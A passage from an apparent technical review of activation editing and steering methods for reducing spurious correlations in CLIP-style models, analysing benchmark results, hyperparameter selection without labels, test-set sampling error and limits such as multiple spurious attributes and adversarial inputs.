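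This favours editing or reading activations inside the network when the images are badly degraded, but it doesn't provide a way to do so without labels. CLIP's class embeddings match only its final image embedding, so a zero-shot user can't compare them directly with activations from an earlier layer. Choosing the right layer also requires some measure of accuracy on shifted data, and the best depth varied between datasets.

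### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares edits with full fine-tuning on the same language model. It measures whether a method can make the model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It doesn't test robustness to distribution shift, so its results are evidence about how well edits control a model, not about whether they make it more reliable.

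The models are instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a larger language model writes 72 answers that contain it, and Gemma's own answers to other instructions serve as 72 negative examples. Each method must then make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ten new instructions. A language model grades every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the overall score 0, so a fluent answer that contains the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

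The edits take place in one of two layers of each model. For methods with an adjustable strength, half of the instructions serve to choose it and the other half to test it. These are the mean scores:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
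| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

(Prompting has a score for each layer because every layer comes with its own list of 500 concepts. Full fine-tuning covers only the first 20 concepts in each list, for reasons of cost.)

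Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. This is true of simple steering vectors, which add the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples. They score less than half as much as LoRA on three of the four lists, and only slightly more than half on the other. On the 9B model, even the best of the trained methods scores well below a prompt.

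The conclusion depends partly on what counts as fine-tuning. LoReFT, the editor from *ReFT*, changes representations and leaves the weights frozen, but Wu and colleagues group it with the fine-tuning baselines because it trains on examples of the desired answers. It beats LoRA on all four lists and beats full fine-tuning on the two lists where both were tested. So an edit can match fine-tuning on this task when it has the same training data. Whether the weights change does not explain why LoReFT does better than the weaker edits.

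ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, lies in between. It learns a single direction w, which is trained both to detect the concept and to make the desired answers more likely when added to the activations. It then adds a multiple of w, as an ordinary steering vector does. It matches full fine-tuning in layer 10 of the smaller model and beats LoRA in layer 20 of the larger one, but does much worse in the later layer of both models.

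Detecting a concept and steering a model towards it call for different directions, at least in this benchmark. The linear probe's direction detects concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, about as well as any method, but it steers worse than the sparse autoencoder, whose AUROC is 0.695. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that adding its direction will have the desired effect. With all the steering methods, increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction.

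The low score for sparse autoencoders may be due more to how Wu and colleagues chose the features than to the features themselves. They relied on automatically generated descriptions, which they acknowledge often concern single words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing the feature that best separated the positive from the negative examples didn't raise the average score, which was 0.157 compared with 0.165 for the original choice.

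Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to this result by using supervision to select and label the features. With this procedure, sparse autoencoders perform almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark, but they lose their main attraction, which was that they needed no labels. LoRA is also a fairly weak baseline, because it scored lower than both LoReFT and prompting on every list in the original results.

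## Choosing and testing an edit without labels

An edit that runs without labels may still require them for choosing its direction, layer and strength. The obvious way to choose is by worst-group accuracy, which can only be measured on images labelled for both the class and the spurious attribute. A user with many such images could train an adapter instead.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) raises a similar problem for methods that train a model on several domains so that it will work on a new one. It argues that such a method is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz carefully implemented and tuned these methods, ordinary training did about as well.

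### Where the settings came from

The edits in earlier sections differ in what guided their settings:

| Method | What somebody has to choose | What guided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | Prompts, weight of the prompt pairs | Apparently accuracy on labelled images |
| RoboShot | Question to the language model | Task description, with the strength fixed in advance |
| LFA | Learning rate, batch size | Labelled validation images |
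| PRISM | Margin, learning rate, number of scenes | Worst-group accuracy on labelled images |
| TIE | Prompts, step size | Training images with true backgrounds (guessed for TIE*) |
| DAT | Neighbours, reference images, exponent | No rule given with the settings |
| LEACE | Direction | Concept labels |
| TextSpan | Attention heads | A person's reading of head descriptions |
| LTC | Attention heads | Class and background labels |
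| SHIFT | Sparse features | A person's judgement |
| Steering in *AxBench* | Strength | Graded answers to half of the instructions |

RoboShot comes closest to needing no tuning, but it still has variants. A user can subtract directions, add directions or do both, with or without first making them orthogonal. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues report worst-group accuracies from 30.2% to 62.5% for these six variants. Their standard version isn't the best of the six, so they didn't pick the best variant for each dataset. Picking the best of subtraction, addition and both for each of their 17 pairs of image dataset and model would have added 1.8 points on average, and 15.4 points for ALIGN on Waterbirds, but a user can't make that choice reliably without labels.

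DAT's exponent on Waterbirds is 10 when the reference images have true background labels, but 1 when CLIP predicts the backgrounds. Noisier groups are a good reason to rely less on density, but they don't determine a specific exponent. However, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* reports that DAT beats TIE over a wide range of settings, though this test covers only Waterbirds with ViT-L/14.

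The choice of layer may also not transfer to other models, as Ravulapalli and colleagues found when they tried their repair on small models from other families.

Adila and colleagues also tested how many labels LFA, RoboShot's trained variant, needs for choosing its settings. They compared a full validation set with 100 random validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-B/32, with the standard deviation over five runs:

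| Dataset | RoboShot | LFA, full validation set | LFA, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.5 | 55.2 ± 0.75 | 53.6 ± 1.76 |
| CelebA | 80.5 | 83.4 ± 1.02 | 83.8 ± 1.17 |
| PACS | 79.7 | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 2.16 |
| VLCS | 25.0 | 36.5 ± 5.0 | 37.4 ± 3.34 |

The smaller set did almost as well. Perhaps the candidate settings all work about equally well, since 100 images are hardly enough to tell them apart. In that case, the researchers had already done much of the tuning when they chose the candidates, which differ between datasets.

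### A selection rule without labels

*SAGE* proposes choosing prompts without labels, a named attribute or a language model. It favours prompts that make the classes' similarity scores differ more, on the grounds that such prompts tend to capture what defines each class.

Strong separation can also come from the background. In the two-axis example, the first axis represents water, and landbirds are on the positive side of the second. One prompt template gives the class embeddings (0.4, −0.6) for waterbird and (−0.4, 0.6) for landbird. Another gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), which put more weight on the background. For a waterbird on water at (0.7, −0.3), the gap between the class scores grows from 0.92 to 1.48 under the second template. But for a landbird with a little water behind it, at (0.3, 0.3), the second template gives the wrong answer, scoring waterbird 0.12 above landbird, where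 the first scores landbird 0.12 higher.

A rule based on average separation would choose the second template if most photographs resembled the first one. *SAGE*'s lead over RoboShot suggests that its rule works on the benchmarks it used. Its success on a new task depends on whether the candidate prompts differ more in how they describe the class or in how strongly they are associated with the background.

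### How much the test set can tell

Users who do label some images still face sampling error. If a group has n test images and the model's true accuracy on such images is p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Adila and colleagues list worst-group sizes of 180 images for CelebA and 642 for Waterbirds. The standard error is 3.0 points for 180 images at 80% accuracy and 2.0 points for 642 images at 50% accuracy. They also note that RoboShot involves no randomness, so repeated runs give the same score. A new sample of photographs would give a different one.

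The listed group sizes often don't match the groups that were scored. For VLCS and CXR14 the listed size is 20, which would allow only multiples of 5%, but RoboShot's scores there include 33.0% and 41.6%. The VLCS scores for ViT-B/32 (20.5%, 22.7%, 29.5% and 33.0%) all fit a group of 88 images, with 18, 20, 26 and 29 correct. With a group of that size, RoboShot gets a net 11 more images right than zero-shot classification on VLCS.

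A group of 20 can't be right for CXR14. The test has 2,661 X-rays in two groups, so the other group would have 2,641. A group of 20 can only score multiples of 5%, so the zero-shot score of 28.9% would have to come from the larger group. Overall accuracy would then be at most 29.4%, but the reported average is 55.3%. The count of six mentioned earlier for HateXplain can't be right either, because RoboShot's scores of 14.0% and 21.1% aren't multiples of one sixth. Both scores fit a group of 57.

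The same arithmetic works on the figures that Lu and colleagues and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* give to two decimals. In the Waterbirds test set, each waterbird group has 642 images and each landbird group 2,255. The COVID-19 sizes are the smallest plausible ones that fit:

| Test and method | Worst-group accuracy | Group size that fits | Correct | Standard error |
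|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50, zero-shot | 35.36% | 642 | 227 | 1.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50, RoboShot | 26.61% | 2,255 | 600 | 0.9 |
| COVID-19, TIE | 52.17% | 23 | 12 | 10.4 |
| COVID-19, DAT | 65.22% | 23 | 15 | 9.9 |
| COVID-19, DAT* | 72.41% | 29 | 21 | 8.3 |

On Waterbirds, the worst group seems to change from a waterbird group to a landbird group after the edit. If so, the fall in worst-group accuracy from 35.36% to 26.61% compares two different groups, and accuracy on the original worst group must have improved or fallen by less. Reporting accuracy for all four groups, rather than only the lowest, would show this.

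On COVID-19, DAT's 13-point lead over TIE is a difference of only three X-rays. Even if DAT correctly classified every X-ray that TIE did, plus three more, that would be no stronger evidence than three coin tosses with the same result, which happens a quarter of the time. DAT*'s lead over DAT is also within the margin of error, and RoboShot's 12-point loss to zero-shot classification is too, or nearly so. The average accuracies are consistent with a test set of 144 X-rays, which is too few for four groups.

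Taking the minimum or maximum of several measured accuracies adds a bias. If four groups each have 180 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 77%. Choosing the best of several settings biases the estimate upward. Suppose twelve settings each have a true accuracy of 80% on a group with 25 validation images. If their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 93%. The settings share the same images, so the real bias is smaller, but only a fresh test set can safely remove it.

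Testing two methods on the same images also has an advantage, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose an edit corrects the predictions for 25% of a group's images and introduces errors on 5%, for a net gain of 20 points. The gain then reaches two standard errors with about 26 images. If the edit corrects 12.5% and introduces errors on 7.5%, the gain is 5 points, and the same test needs about 316 images. A small labelled sample can therefore confirm a large gain but can't rank two nearly equal edits.

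Even 26 images can be hard to find, since a random sample of CelebA would need about 2,600 photographs to include that many blond men. Using CLIP to select candidates for a person to check takes less work, but it can miss the blond men that CLIP recognises worst.

### When nobody knows the spurious attribute

Unlabelled images can show that an attribute exists but not that it is spurious. Photographs from Waterbirds vary by bird and by background, and might form four clusters. The clusters would look the same if the task were to classify the background instead of the bird. Only the class names identify the task here, so any method for discovering spurious attributes also needs class names, labels or a person's judgement.

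One approach is to guess groups from the model's errors, as Zhang and Ré do with zero-shot CLIP. This requires class labels but no attribute labels. The groups can guide training, but they don't provide a direction to delete, because they don't show what the misclassified images have in common. A wrong label or an unusual pose can also cause an error.

Clustering can make the common factor easier to see. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* describes *RaVL*, a 2024 method by Varma and colleagues that clusters image regions to find the ones behind a spurious correlation, then fine-tunes the model to rely less on them. Clustering regions works better for a metal token or a coloured patch than for an attribute such as age, which isn't confined to one part of a photograph.

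The inputs that activate a sparse feature give a rough description of it. SHIFT is the clearest success here, and more than tripled worst-group accuracy on the biographies. Marks and colleagues didn't need gender labels, but they knew what a profession is and could recognise gender when they saw it. Somebody who doesn't know which signs of a disease are genuine would find the same judgement much harder on chest X-rays.

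PerceptionCLIP (An and colleagues, 2024) first infers the context of an image, such as its background, and then classifies the object given that context, instead of deleting the attribute. Its candidate contexts can come from a language model together with large-scale retrieval of images and captions, so the user doesn't have to supply them all. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, PerceptionCLIP had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification in six of nine comparisons. Worst-group accuracy rose by 22 points with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds but fell from 18.1% to 12.6% on FMoW. The prompts in these tests already named the relevant kind of attribute, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method discovers attributes.

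### Reasoning about the task or recalling a benchmark

RoboShot and PRISM use a language model to name the attribute. For Waterbirds, the right answer is "background". A model could infer this from the fact that ducks are often photographed on lakes, or from the words "landbird" and "waterbird". It could also have been trained on papers about the dataset, which has been public since 2019.

The wording of the questions makes recall easier. Adila and colleagues ask for "biased/spurious differences", a phrase typical of this research. Molahasani and colleagues ask for potential bias attributes in "zero-shot classification using CLIP". They later ask for scene descriptions and give an example with pandas, camels, bamboo and desert. The language model has already written the list of attributes by then, so the example can't have produced it, but it does steer the scenes towards backgrounds.

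RoboShot with GPT-2 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12 points. This gain can't come from recall, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 before Sagawa and colleagues published the dataset. Using ChatGPT instead raised accuracy further. Its training data could have included descriptions of Waterbirds, but ChatGPT is also a much better model and was given a clearer question, so the extra gain isn't evidence of recall.

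Less familiar datasets offer a weak test. When a method's original paper hadn't covered a dataset, Lu and colleagues used tools such as ChatGPT to write the spurious prompts. RoboShot then raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC, a skin-lesion dataset, from 42.2% to 53.3%, but lowered it on COVID-19 and FMoW. Researchers had already written about the coloured patches in ISIC images, so the one improvement came on the dataset about which a language model had the most to recall. But three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, the COVID-19 result is noisy, and medical and satellite images differ from bird photographs in many other ways.

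The main experiments on RoboShot, TIE and DAT all use public datasets. A better test would use private photographs with an unfamiliar spurious attribute. For instance, a researcher could photograph waterbirds and landbirds on the same backgrounds but use flash for only one group. If a language model still answered "background", its answer would describe birds in general, or the Waterbirds dataset, rather than the new photographs.

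Reasoning from class names would not reveal the flash. This limitation is more serious for a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays, because no general text would mention the metal tokens in those images. Zero-shot CLIP is less affected, since it learned its associations from internet captions and a language model may have learned many of the same ones.

### Several spurious attributes at once

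Real photographs usually have more than one misleading feature, and deleting one can expose another. Suppose a photograph shows a duck on a pond next to a bird feeder. The duck adds 0.2 to the score for waterbird, the pond adds 0.4 and the feeder subtracts 0.4. The total is 0.2, so the prediction is correct. Deleting the pond's contribution leaves −0.2, so the prediction becomes wrong. The classifier gives the feeder the same weight as before, but the pond no longer cancels it out. A classifier retrained on the edited embeddings may also learn to give the feeder more weight.

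Deleting every suspected attribute can also remove useful information. If ten directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the direction that separates the birds, deleting all ten removes 40% of that direction's squared length, 4% for each.

The limited evidence fits these concerns. When Yang and colleagues tested the calibrated projection on CelebA, it gave erratic results when removing two or three attributes at once. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), which uses language to separate spurious attributes from classes during training, leaves open how such methods scale to several spurious correlations. It also warns that current methods may not be enough when a task combines spurious features with label noise, scarce data or classes that vary widely. FMoW doesn't provide evidence on handling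 several spurious attributes, because its five regions are values of a single attribute.

The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Two classes and three attributes with two values each make 16 groups, so DAT would need 2,048 reference images at its CelebA setting of 128 per group. When a group has too few images, DAT treats it as infinitely sparse, which sets that group's corrected score to zero. Rare combinations are the most likely to have too few, so DAT could lose its correction for the groups that most need one. Accuracy estimates also become less precise as groups get smaller. If two further attributes split the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set evenly into four parts of 45 images, the standard error at 80% accuracy doubles from 3 to 6 points.

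### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one altered slightly to cause an error, usually by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. Such a change needn't correspond to any named concept, so a language model couldn't list it.

A simple calculation suggests that deleting a direction can even make some images easier to attack. Let w be the difference between the two class embeddings. A small change δ to the image moves the embedding by roughly Jδ, where J is the encoder's matrix of derivatives, so the score difference changes by wᵀJδ. If the attacker can make changes of length at most ε, the largest effect is

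$$\varepsilon\,\lVert J^\top w \rVert$$

After a projection P, w becomes Pw. Suppose the encoder is equally sensitive in all directions, so that the attacker's influence is proportional to the length of w. In the two-axis example, w is (0.8, −1.2), and deleting the background leaves (0, −1.2), which is 83% as long. But the score difference for a waterbird on water at (0.7, −0.3) falls from 0.92 to 0.36, which is 39% of its original value, so an attacker can cause an error with a change less than half as large as before. The same edit corrects the prediction for the landbird on water.

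Real encoders aren't equally sensitive in all directions, so only an experiment could show how large this effect is. The main experiments on RoboShot, TIE and DAT include no images altered in this way. The closest evidence comes from Joseph and colleagues, who found improved robustness to words written across a photograph. A sparse feature can represent written words, so the edit can switch that feature off. But an attacker who knows about the edit can choose pixel changes that act along directions the edit leaves in place.
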